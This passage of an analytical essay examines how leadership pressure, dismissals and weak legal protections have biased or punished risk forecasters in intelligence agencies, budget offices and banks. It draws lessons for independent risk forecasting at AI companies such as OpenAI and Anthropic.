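| Order to change the estimate | A research leader tells forecasters to lower 50% to 20% | A lot, unless the order comes from the chief executive |
| Choice of author | The company gives the forecast to someone known to be relaxed about cyber risk | It moves the choice to another manager, who may want the same answer |
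| Choice of question | Leaders ask about the model without the tools that hackers would give it | Something, if the unit may add its own questions |
| Repeated demands for review | Leaders query every alarming draft and accept reassuring ones at once | Little, because any unit has to answer reasonable questions |
| Self-censorship | A forecaster lowers the estimate before showing it to anyone | It removes fear of the research leader, but not the wish to be invited back |

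Repeated review can bias a forecast even if everyone is honest. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance of crossing the cyber threshold, and a team's drafts scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. Research leaders accept any draft below 40% and send back any draft above it for one fresh attempt. The half accepted immediately average about 32% and the redone half average 40%, so the final forecasts average about 36%. With unlimited attempts, the average would fall to about 32%, 8 points below what the evidence supports. Real second drafts are not fully independent of the first, so the effect would usually be smaller.

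### Rovner's theory of public commitment

Rovner argues that leaders pressure intelligence analysts, whom they are free to ignore, because they need the analysts' support to persuade other people. Intelligence agencies have secret information, so their endorsement suggests that a leader knows more than the critics do. Cautious estimates with recorded disagreements are of little use in persuading people.

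Rovner argues that leaders politicize an estimate only when they have publicly committed to a policy and at least one "critical constituency" opposes it. A critical constituency is a domestic group that can wreck the policy or the leader's career, such as voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a determined single-issue movement. He expects leaders to apply direct pressure when their commitment is firm and the issue is very divisive, and to drop hints when the commitment is weaker or the issue less divisive.

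He tested this against the view that closeness causes politicization, and found that closeness explained politicization poorly. The organisation of American intelligence stayed the same through the 1960s, but President Johnson's treatment of it changed. In 1964 his administration ignored two estimates that undercut the reasons for fighting in Vietnam. By 1967 he had committed himself to the war, an antiwar movement had formed, and his officials pressed the CIA over an estimate of enemy strength. British intelligence agencies work more closely with ministers than American agencies do with the White House, yet both governments pressed their agencies in much the same way before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

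These comparisons show that closeness doesn't determine when leaders apply pressure, but it could still determine how far analysts give way. Comparing countries is also difficult because they may choose distance in response to pressure. Lamanna (2011) suggests that the United States keeps intelligence further from policymakers because its more open and less centralized politics gives leaders stronger reasons to politicize intelligence. If so, distance could be preventing a good deal of politicization in America even though the results look no better than Britain's. Rovner also chose episodes around famous controversies, so it is hard to tell how often leaders commit themselves publicly and then leave their analysts alone.

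### What an AI company commits itself to

The nearest equivalent at an AI company is an announced launch date. Suppose a company says in March that its next model will go on sale on 1 June, and in April its forecasters raise their estimate of the model's chance of crossing the cyber threshold from 20% to 50%. A delay in February, before the announcement, would have lost the company some research time, but in April executives would also have to explain it to customers and investors. Rovner's theory therefore predicts more pressure on the forecasters in April than in February, whether they are independent or embedded in research.

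Anthropic made a larger commitment in November 2026, when it offered shares. A share offering gives a company a strong reason to reassure investors, because they can sell, and a reassuring forecast based on information that only the company has would be especially persuasive to them. But under American securities law, investors can sue a company that misleads them about a known risk. Executives who face both pressures may prefer that nobody write down a number, but a forecast without one would be useless to managers.

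Pressure can make forecasts more alarming as well as more reassuring. A forecast that the next model is harmless could embarrass a chief executive who has publicly paused releases for safety reasons, as Dario Amodei did in November. Leaders have likewise wanted intelligence estimates to show a small enemy in one case and a large threat in another.

Rovner's main remedy for politicization is to keep estimates secret, because every case he studied came after the estimates had entered public debate. This conflicts with calls for AI companies to be more open. By his reasoning, publishing risk reports gives AI executives a reason to care about the wording. But outsiders can't check a secret forecast, and a company can easily ignore a forecast it never publishes.

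### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

In May 1967, the American military command in Saigon put enemy strength in South Vietnam at 292,000. The CIA thought the total was probably around 500,000. Most of the gap came from irregulars, such as part-time guerrillas and village self-defence forces, whom the command had counted poorly for years. The command was also telling the public that it was wearing the enemy down.

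The CIA's own history of the dispute describes its officers' attempts to settle the number. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, privately told CIA analyst George Allen that he shared the 500,000 estimate but that the total had to stay within 300,000 because "this is a command position". Colonel Daniel Graham defended the lower figure in the negotiations and admitted years later that he hadn't believed it. According to Allen, Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, told the CIA's chief negotiator, George Carver, that the true figure was "beside the point" because publishing a much larger one would be a disaster.

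In September, Carver gave in and agreed to leave the irregulars out of the count. The estimate published in November put the enemy's military force at no more than 208,000, compared with about 300,000 the year before. The text described the whole organisation as considerably larger, but the table at the front showed the lower numbers. The enemy launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam eleven weeks later.

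Some CIA officials defended the deal. Carver thought the enemy's failure to follow up on Tet showed that the agreed figures were roughly right. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysis, called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy". However, Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, later testified that they had known the ceiling was artificial. They did so in a libel case that the former commander, General William Westmoreland, brought against CBS and dropped before a verdict.

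This is the best comparison of reporting lines in the intelligence cases because analysts in both places were counting the same enemy. The command's analysts were closer to the evidence. A CIA paper, *The 'Order of Battle' Problem*, explains that Washington had largely deferred to them because they had more raw data and more staff. Hawkins evidently knew enough to reach the higher number, but his superiors would not let him report it. The CIA's analysts did not answer to those superiors, so they could put 500,000 in writing.

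Their independence failed higher up in the CIA. Its director, Richard Helms, wanted an agreed figure and was already fighting the military over whether bombing North Vietnam worked. Witnesses disagree about whether he ordered Carver to give in. A head of forecasting at an AI company could also have to choose between pushing for a 50% estimate and saving influence for a different dispute with research leaders. The compromise also shows how much a definition can matter. Once both sides had agreed not to count irregulars, nobody had to dispute the evidence about them. Similarly, nobody would have to dispute a model's hacking scores if the forecast covered only what the model can do without tools.

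### Choosing the authors in 1976

In the Team B exercise of 1976, outsiders produced the assessment that some politicians wanted. A board of presidential advisers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union and proposed that outside experts write a competing assessment. CIA director William Colby refused in 1975. The next year, President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, and the new director, George Bush, agreed to the proposal. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), three outside panels covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy, and strategic policy and objectives.

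The last of these caused most of the controversy. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led it, and CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and Daniel Graham among those present. Graham, by then a general, had defended the low count of enemy forces in Vietnam and was now helping to raise the estimate of the Soviet threat.

The Senate intelligence committee investigated the exercise and reported its findings in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. It considered outside review legitimate and some of the outsiders' criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But it thought the exercise was less useful than it could have been because Pipes's panel represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

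Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report with a sympathetic introduction that endorses its complaint that official analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Rovner's theory fits the timing well, since Ford was responding to a threat to his nomination. But the theory predicts direct pressure, and Ford never told analysts what to write. Rovner thinks Ford held back because he hoped to return to arms control after the election.

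The episode shows that the choice of outside assessors can bias a forecast. Pipes and his colleagues did not depend on the CIA for their careers, and their conclusion can be explained without supposing that anyone pressured them, because whoever chose the panel could predict it. An AI company could likewise get a reassuring forecast from honest outsiders by picking people who already doubt the danger, or an alarming one by picking people who don't.

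### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had stockpiled between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. No earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons. Rovner's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) notes that the new upper limit came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not from new information. The agencies also stated definitely for the first time that Iraq had biological weapons, and part of that case relied heavily on a source known as Curveball. Investigators found no such stockpiles after the invasion.

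The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented on nuclear weapons. It did not think there was compelling evidence that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire them. It doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq wanted were for enriching uranium, and it considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious. The bureau was right on these points, but it did not dissent from the mistaken judgements on chemical and biological weapons.

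This suggests that distance alone doesn't protect judgement. The bureau, whose head reports to the Secretary of State, doubted the nuclear case, while the CIA, which is more separate from policymakers, supported it. The bureau's place in the State Department doesn't explain its record either, because it had joined the compromise over Vietnam in 1967. The rule that estimates record dissents did help, because it let the bureau disagree without having to win the argument. The public benefited much less, because the CIA's unclassified version, published three days after the estimate went to Congress, played down the disagreements and dropped phrases such as "we judge".

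Two official inquiries looked for pressure on the analysts. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005. According to the Arizona Daily Star, both found no evidence of political pressure from the White House. However, the Robb-Silberman commission added that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged scepticism.

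Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005, replied in 2006 that the inquiries had used the wrong method. Investigators had essentially asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, he wrote, and that "would have caught only the crudest attempts at politicization". He said the administration's repeated requests for material to help the case for war drew staff away from other questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) highlighted another of his statements, that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Together these claims suggest officials wanted supporting details more than an overall judgement.

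Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, answered that it had interviewed more than 250 analysts, including Pillar, and that none had reported pressure at the time (Washington Examiner, *"Politicized" Intelligence and the CIA*). Pillar had written that reports supporting the administration's policy passed more easily through the agencies' approval process. *Politicizing intelligence?*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, countered that this meant the agencies had politicized themselves.

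The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The interviews are good evidence that officials did not order analysts to change their conclusions, but weak evidence about self-censorship, which people may not notice in themselves. If managers approve convenient reports faster because they know what the White House wants, the cause lies partly with the managers and partly with the White House. Rovner describes a similar drift in the estimates of Iraq's weapons. Before mid-2002, analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but were open about how little they knew. Their estimates then became more certain without better evidence. Once the estimates were public, the agencies were reluctant to revise them, even when inspectors returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived programme.

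Pressure was only one cause of the analysts' errors about Iraq. After inspectors left in 1998, analysts had to infer the country's capabilities from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, which misled them. Distance from the White House would not have corrected that inference. Pillar also distinguished any effect of pressure on analysts' work from officials' selective use of intelligence in public (Council on Foreign Relations). Even an accurate estimate can't prevent such selective use. In 2008, Senator John Rockefeller accused the administration of presenting unsubstantiated intelligence as fact (War on the Rocks).

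### Complaints at Central Command

In 2015, analysts complained that officers at US Central Command, which was running the war against Islamic State, were making the analysts' assessments more optimistic. Rovner notes in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that the analysts were Defense Intelligence Agency civilians who accused the command's officials of "improperly reworking" their conclusions. The agency was outside the command, but the managers who approved the analysts' work answered to the general in charge of the campaign.

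Investigators disagreed. A House Republican task force reported in August 2016 that assessments approved by the command's senior leaders were more positive than events justified, and consistently more positive than those of other agencies. It cited a survey in which 40% of responding analysts at the command said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in early 2017 that the evidence did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that leaders had falsified intelligence, but did find poor communication and a widespread belief among analysts that their leaders were distorting their work.

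War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* compared the complaints with the 1967 dispute. In both cases, the people running a war supervised the people measuring its progress. But Hawkins and McChristian eventually admitted that the Vietnam figure was artificial, and no similar admission settled the later case. A manager who edits an assessment may be correcting a mistake or hiding bad news, and an investigator reading the drafts years later may not be able to tell which.

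### Whether some politicization is worth accepting

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that analysts cannot be both useful and entirely free of politics, because an assessment of an important and disputed subject almost always favours somebody's policy. In his view, analysts who avoid this by hedging every conclusion or staying away from policymakers will have little influence. Moretti's *The Psychological Puzzle* quotes Betts's observation that busy policymakers pay more attention to analysts who simplify and advocate than to those who complicate.

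A demand for better arguments can be hard to distinguish from pressure for a particular conclusion. Rovner recounts that when Robert Gates sent drafts back for revision at the CIA in the 1980s, he said he was demanding better arguments, but some analysts believed he wanted more alarming views of the Soviet Union. Rovner left the case out of his tests because he couldn't establish whether politicization had occurred.

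Betts's argument is convincing when decision-makers influence which question an analyst answers, but much less so when they influence the answer. Research leaders who ask for the risk of a training run with half as much hacking practice are shaping the forecast in a way that makes it more useful. If they ask the team to report 20% when the evidence supports 50%, the forecast may win more attention, but it will be wrong. Betts did not defend this second kind of influence, and his classification of politicization includes the "deliberate corruption" of conclusions. After the invasion of Iraq, he wrote that George Tenet, the CIA director who had given clear judgements based on ambiguous evidence, "may have strayed too far from the Kent model" of keeping some distance from policymakers.

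### Optimism in budget forecasts

Governments have a motive to forecast strong growth and small deficits, because a favorable forecast lets them postpone tax rises and spending cuts. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, the forecasts were too optimistic, and the error was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead.

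| How far ahead | Overestimate of annual growth (percentage points) | Overestimate of the budget balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two years | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Three years | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Forecasting three years ahead, a government with the average bias would predict a deficit of 1.5% of GDP and end up with 3%. Some of this could be honest error, since recessions surprise everyone. But Frankel and Jesse Schreger reported in 2016 that private forecasters, who faced the same surprises, were generally less optimistic than governments.

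Their work on the eurozone is especially relevant to AI companies because it involves a threshold, the eurozone's deficit limit of 3% of GDP. From 1999 to 2007, governments avoided forecasting deficits above the limit, while private forecasters did not. In a 2013 paper, Frankel and Schreger also found that governments already over the limit were especially likely to predict rapid improvements that did not happen. If an AI company must act when a forecast crosses a capability threshold, it has a similar incentive to keep the forecast just below that threshold.

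Independent forecasting seems to help. In the 2013 study, the bias was smaller in eurozone countries where an independent fiscal institution provided budget forecasts. In his earlier study, Frankel singled out Chile, where panels of independent experts estimate the long-run growth rate and copper price that the budget depends on. Chile's official forecasts were not overoptimistic, even in booms. These comparisons don't prove that independence reduced the bias, because a government that already wants honest budgets is more likely to set up independent forecasting. Independent forecasters can also be wrong in the same direction for years. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which took over the official forecasts in 2010, repeatedly predicted a productivity recovery that didn't happen.

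Embedded and independent forecasters may be suited to different horizons. Forecasters who work beside researchers have the greatest advantage when predicting the next few weeks or months, because early training results are informative over that period. When they forecast two or three years ahead, they have fewer such results and more freedom to choose their assumptions. Frankel found the most optimism in government forecasts at these longer horizons. If AI companies resemble governments in this respect, independence is worth more for forecasts about the model after next than for forecasts about the model in training.

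### Pressure on risk assessments at AI companies

The clearest public example at an AI company is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The tests took about a week, and staff said the company had planned a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, when it had previously allowed months.

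These reports fit Rovner's emphasis on public commitments, but they describe time pressure, which may cause a tester to miss a dangerous ability even if nobody wants a particular answer. In December 2025, Wired reported something closer to politicization in OpenAI's economic research. According to Wired, a departing economist, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Other sources thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI disputed this. The research concerned jobs and the economy, not catastrophic risk.

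When an estimate is close to a threshold, a small preference for good news would be enough to change the outcome, and the bias could be very hard to spot. Anthropic faced such a case when it privately estimated that its AI speed-up was just under its early-warning threshold, and METR doubted that it was still under. Nothing public suggested that anyone at Anthropic had pressed for the lower figure.

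This record is very thin. It consists mostly of press reports that rely on unnamed or departing employees, and the companies contest parts of it. No public inquiry has examined drafts of an AI company's risk forecast or questioned the forecasters under oath, as happened with the Vietnam figures. There is also no publicly proven case of an executive making forecasters change a probability of severe harm, but the companies publish so few probabilities that outsiders would find such a change almost impossible to detect.

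## Does formal independence survive unwelcome findings?

Leaders who can't change an assessment can still punish the people who wrote it by dismissing their unit's head, reassigning its staff or closing it. The people who remain will see that unwelcome findings can be punished. In one recent American case, analysts kept their finding despite pressure from above, but the people who led them lost their jobs. The record at AI companies is shorter and more disputed.

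### The Venezuela assessment

In January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, for an assessment of a Venezuelan gang called Tren de Aragua. President Trump wanted to deport suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act, which covers citizens of a country at war with the United States or invading it. His case depended on the claim that Venezuela's government directed the gang.

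CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, by Emily Harding, uses press reports to reconstruct a dispute over a National Intelligence Council assessment. In late February 2025, the council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act against the gang on 15 March anyway. Nine days later, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's chair to "rethink" the assessment. According to leaked emails, Kent wrote on 3 April that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard and the president). The council published a second version on 7 April, which added context and recorded a partial dissent by the FBI but reached the same main conclusion.

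Harding also gives an innocent explanation. More than a month had passed, and officials had new interviews with detained migrants that Kent may have wanted the council to consider. That would justify asking for an update, but it doesn't explain why Kent worried about who might use the document. Gabbard's office called the report about the emails "false and fabricated". The requests to rewrite came after the president had publicly committed himself, which fits Rovner's theory of politicization.

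In May, the government released the second version in response to an open records request. About a week later, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. Her office told the Associated Press that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples. The office also said Gabbard was working to end the "politicization of the intelligence community". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

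Gabbard's office, ODNI, later gave another reason in an August 2025 *Fact Sheet*, which said she had removed "partisan former NIC leadership" for leaking classified information to reporters. Both reasons could be true, but the fact sheet offers no evidence of leaking. As *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (2025) observes, both sides agree American intelligence faces a politicization crisis. They disagree about who is responsible, so an accusation of politicization can't by itself show whether a dismissal protected honest analysis or punished it.

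### The National Intelligence Council since the dismissals

Some former officials believe the dismissals frightened everyone else. Julia Curlee, a CIA analyst for 20 years, argued in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and revoked security clearances were leading analysts to keep quiet. In The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* (2026), a man with 41 years in intelligence says he and 36 other people lost their clearances without a warning or a specific allegation. An account in Lawfare calls silence "the rational response" to a job market that punishes people who speak out.

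These writers experienced the purges directly, but most of them lost something in them, and they are partly guessing what serving analysts think. The council's work provides some evidence against their view. Griffin recalls in *Estimating the estimators* that in March 2026 the Washington Post revealed a council report which concluded that even a large American assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's regime. The United States had just gone to war there, so the council was still reaching unwelcome conclusions ten months after Gabbard fired its leaders. But outsiders can't count the conclusions that analysts softened or never wrote down.

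The council lost far more people in 2026. By late June, about 20 had left or lost their posts, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). The official who effectively led the council was on administrative leave. The cuts began under Gabbard and continued under Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator whom Trump made acting director in June. A month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) described a "whole-scale hollowing out" of the council.

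This is hard to blame on any particular finding. Trump wanted a smaller Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the whole office shrank. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had long wanted to cut it and called the return of 45 or 50 officers to their home agencies "a step in the right direction". Some critics of how Pulte made the cuts also thought the office was too big.

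Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August, has reversed some of his predecessors' decisions. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Clayton wanted to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the intelligence agencies. By November he was asking some former staff to come back, according to an NBC report summarised in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). The office then had fewer than 1,000 employees, down from slightly more than 2,000 when Trump returned to power.

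But the council depends mainly on officers lent by other agencies, and Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported on 23 November that the CIA was reluctant to lend them. A forecasting unit at an AI company could have the same problem if it borrowed its experts from research. Research leaders could weaken the unit by keeping their best people busy with other work, without dismissing anyone.

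The law gave the council little protection. Congress requires it to exist, but the director can dismiss its members at will. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* points out that officials removed senior staff, revoked clearances and reorganised offices without changing any related law.

### The Defense Intelligence Agency and two long-range offices

In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, reporters had obtained the agency's preliminary assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, which contradicted Trump's claim that they had obliterated it. Officials cited a loss of confidence in Kruse without explaining it, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a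 loyalty test. The assessment is an obvious possible motive, but on the same day Hegseth also removed two admirals who had nothing to do with it. A military officer in Kruse's position has no fixed term, so Hegseth did not have to give a better reason.

Gabbard closed the council's Strategic Futures Group that same month. The group looked decades ahead and produced a public report, *Global Trends*, every four years. According to the ODNI fact sheet, it had neglected its purpose, and its latest draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda "counter to all of the current President’s national security priorities". Former officials told the New York Times that its climate change material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

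Faulty analysis would be a good reason to reject a forecast, but the fact sheet doesn't identify any. Whether a forecast fits the president's priorities has no bearing on its accuracy. If an AI company judged forecasts by whether they fit its release plans, it would reject a correct forecast of a 70% risk.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had survived much longer. It opened in 1973 to compare American military power with that of other countries, often looking 20 or 30 years ahead. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed for more than four decades. According to CNAS (2025), it had only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million. Hegseth ordered its closure in March 2025.

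Hegseth's spokesman said the closure would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Hegseth also wanted a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office around his priorities. Republicans had accused the office of funding projects unrelated to its mission, and Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed the closure and the savings, according to Fox News (2025). CNAS, a think tank, replied that the office, whose work was often contrarian, had foreseen China's military challenge decades in advance. The New York Times (2025) noted that the office took on high-risk research that other parts of the Pentagon were unlikely to do and that sometimes had no immediate use.

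Nobody has publicly linked the closure to a particular finding, so it is weak evidence that the office was punished for its findings. It is better evidence that long-range forecasters are easy to cut, because a secretary who closes such an office saves money now, while any warning he loses might have helped a successor. AI forecasters studying models two generations ahead would be easy to cut for the same reason.

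The office's current status is unclear. The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* says the Pentagon restored it with a smaller budget. But a June list by the Department of Defense (2026) puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Perhaps the Pentagon restored some of the office's work but not the director's post.

### What a legal mandate protected at the Pentagon

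The Pentagon's weapons testing office had firmer legal protection because Congress requires it to exist. The office checks whether major weapons work before the armed forces spend billions on them. Its findings can delay a project that its own department wants, so its job is closer to that of an AI company's risk staff than most intelligence work is. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered staff cuts that he said would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

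The office still exists because the law stopped Hegseth from abolishing it, but the law did not guarantee enough people to do the work. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. That August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the public had lost access to more information about weapons.

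### Hungary's fiscal council

Hungary created an independent fiscal council in 2009 to produce economic forecasts and assess the government's budgets. Its three members had nine-year terms and a staff of economists. Its chair, George Kopits, was a former International Monetary Fund economist.

After Viktor Orbán's government took office in 2010, Hungary's Fiscal Council criticised the government's budget plans and the forecasts behind them. At the end of that year, parliament removed the council's funding for its staff and changed its membership. The new council consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by Hungary's president. It had no comparable team of economists.

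From 2012, Hungary's new constitution gave the fiscal council the power to block a budget, which the old council never had, but the new council had lost most of its ability to produce its own forecasts. Something similar happened to the National Intelligence Council, which took on work from three intelligence centers in Gabbard's 2025 reorganisation and lost many of its senior experts a year later. If a company gives forecasters a veto over training runs but no staff to study those runs, the forecasters will probably never use it.

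Hungary is a clearer case than the Office of Net Assessment because the council lost its staff within months of its criticism and the government's objections. The members' long terms didn't help them, because the governing party had the votes to rewrite the law. An independent fiscal institution can restrain optimism in budgets only as long as the government tolerates it.

### Strong risk officers at American banks

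Famous dismissals can't show how independent risk staff usually fare. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied a broader sample of more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was.

The index was higher if a bank had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive or among the five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and how much banking experience its members had. Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with several outcomes, including tail risk, measured as a bank's average share return on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

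Banks with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and higher profits and shareholder returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

These results are encouraging for a separate forecasting unit, but they don't prove that strong risk officers caused the smaller losses. A cautious chief executive might promote the risk officer and also turn down risky loans. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences, such as a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a new chief executive. The results could also understate how useful the officers are, if banks planning to take more risk hire stronger risk officers first.

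The index also measures a risk officer's status, but doesn't show what happened when the officer objected to a profitable loan. An officer paid nearly as much as the chief executive might be hard to ignore, or might have earned that pay by rarely objecting. The study supports giving an AI company's head of forecasting seniority and access to the board, but it doesn't show how much either would help after an unwelcome forecast.

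### Posts and computing power at OpenAI

Aleksander Madry had led OpenAI's Preparedness team for about nine months when the company moved him in July 2024. Chief executive Sam Altman said Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and OpenAI said he would continue to contribute to safety. Two other executives took over the team. There is no public evidence that Madry had produced a forecast Altman disliked, but his move and the departure of a later head, Dylan Scandinaro, after about six months show that the job had no fixed term. At that rate, a head who makes a forecast about a model due in a year will often have left the job before the model arrives.

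OpenAI made a more explicit promise to its Superalignment team. In July 2023, it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company acquired more. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall to 2.5% after three years. The announcement also set no timetable for delivering the compute.

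When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the team in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Unnamed sources told Fortune that leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests and never delivered the promised amount. Researchers at a fast-growing company compete for chips, so the refusals may not have been a punishment. But a team that has to ask for each allocation doesn't control its own budget, even if the company has publicly promised it a percentage.

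### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is the closest case at an AI company to the removals in American intelligence. They were safety researchers, and no public account describes them as forecasters. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2 October 2026) relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

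ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not publish the details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage other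 staff from disagreeing openly.

The public can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, especially about security flaws, and even a good researcher can break a confidentiality rule. But a rule this broad can give managers an excuse to remove someone they find inconvenient. It would help to know what the researchers shared, whether METR was entitled to receive it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who weren't critics. An outside investigator could answer these questions without publishing the sensitive material.

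OpenAI kept working with METR, and six weeks later named it as one of its four embedded assessors. That counts against the idea that the company wanted to end outside scrutiny, but it is less reassuring for employees. METR has its own funding and reputation, and its staff would still have jobs if OpenAI ended the arrangement, but an OpenAI researcher who tells METR something useful could lose their salary and perhaps unvested shares.

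### What whistleblower law protects

An employee who wants to report a danger has more legal protection than in 2024, when American law had no such protection specific to frontier AI. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting AI progress, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose valuable shares as a result. Vox reported the terms in May, and the publicity led OpenAI to drop its threat to departing employees' shares.

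California's SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop employees from making the reports it protects. If a covered employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had a legitimate, independent reason to dismiss them anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal costs.

But the law doesn't cover telling an outside evaluator, so the three OpenAI researchers could not claim this protection just for talking to METR. They would need to have reported a covered danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a colleague with the power to investigate.

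The law also doesn't clearly cover disputes over forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 50% chance of crossing the cyber threshold within 90 days, and a manager insists on publishing 20%. Reporting this might qualify for protection if the forecaster reasonably believes that the company's conduct creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It might not if the company has already secured the model, because suppressing the forecast would then create little danger. False public statements about catastrophic risk could break another part of the law, which would give the forecaster a separate reason to report.

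The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches to the authorities and sometimes those who disclose them to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. This protection is broader than California's, but it will be of limited use to a researcher whose job and employer are in San Francisco.

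Anthropic's November share sale added another protection. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. A forecaster could rely on it if executives told investors that a risk was low after seeing an internal estimate that it was high. It wouldn't cover an ordinary argument about whether the estimate should be 20% or 50%.

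### Which protections held

| Protection | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Members of Hungary's fiscal council | Parliament changed the law before their terms ended |
| Own budget | Superalignment | OpenAI's leaders still controlled each allocation, according to Fortune |
| Legal mandate | National Intelligence Council and Pentagon testing office | Both survived but lost much of their capacity |
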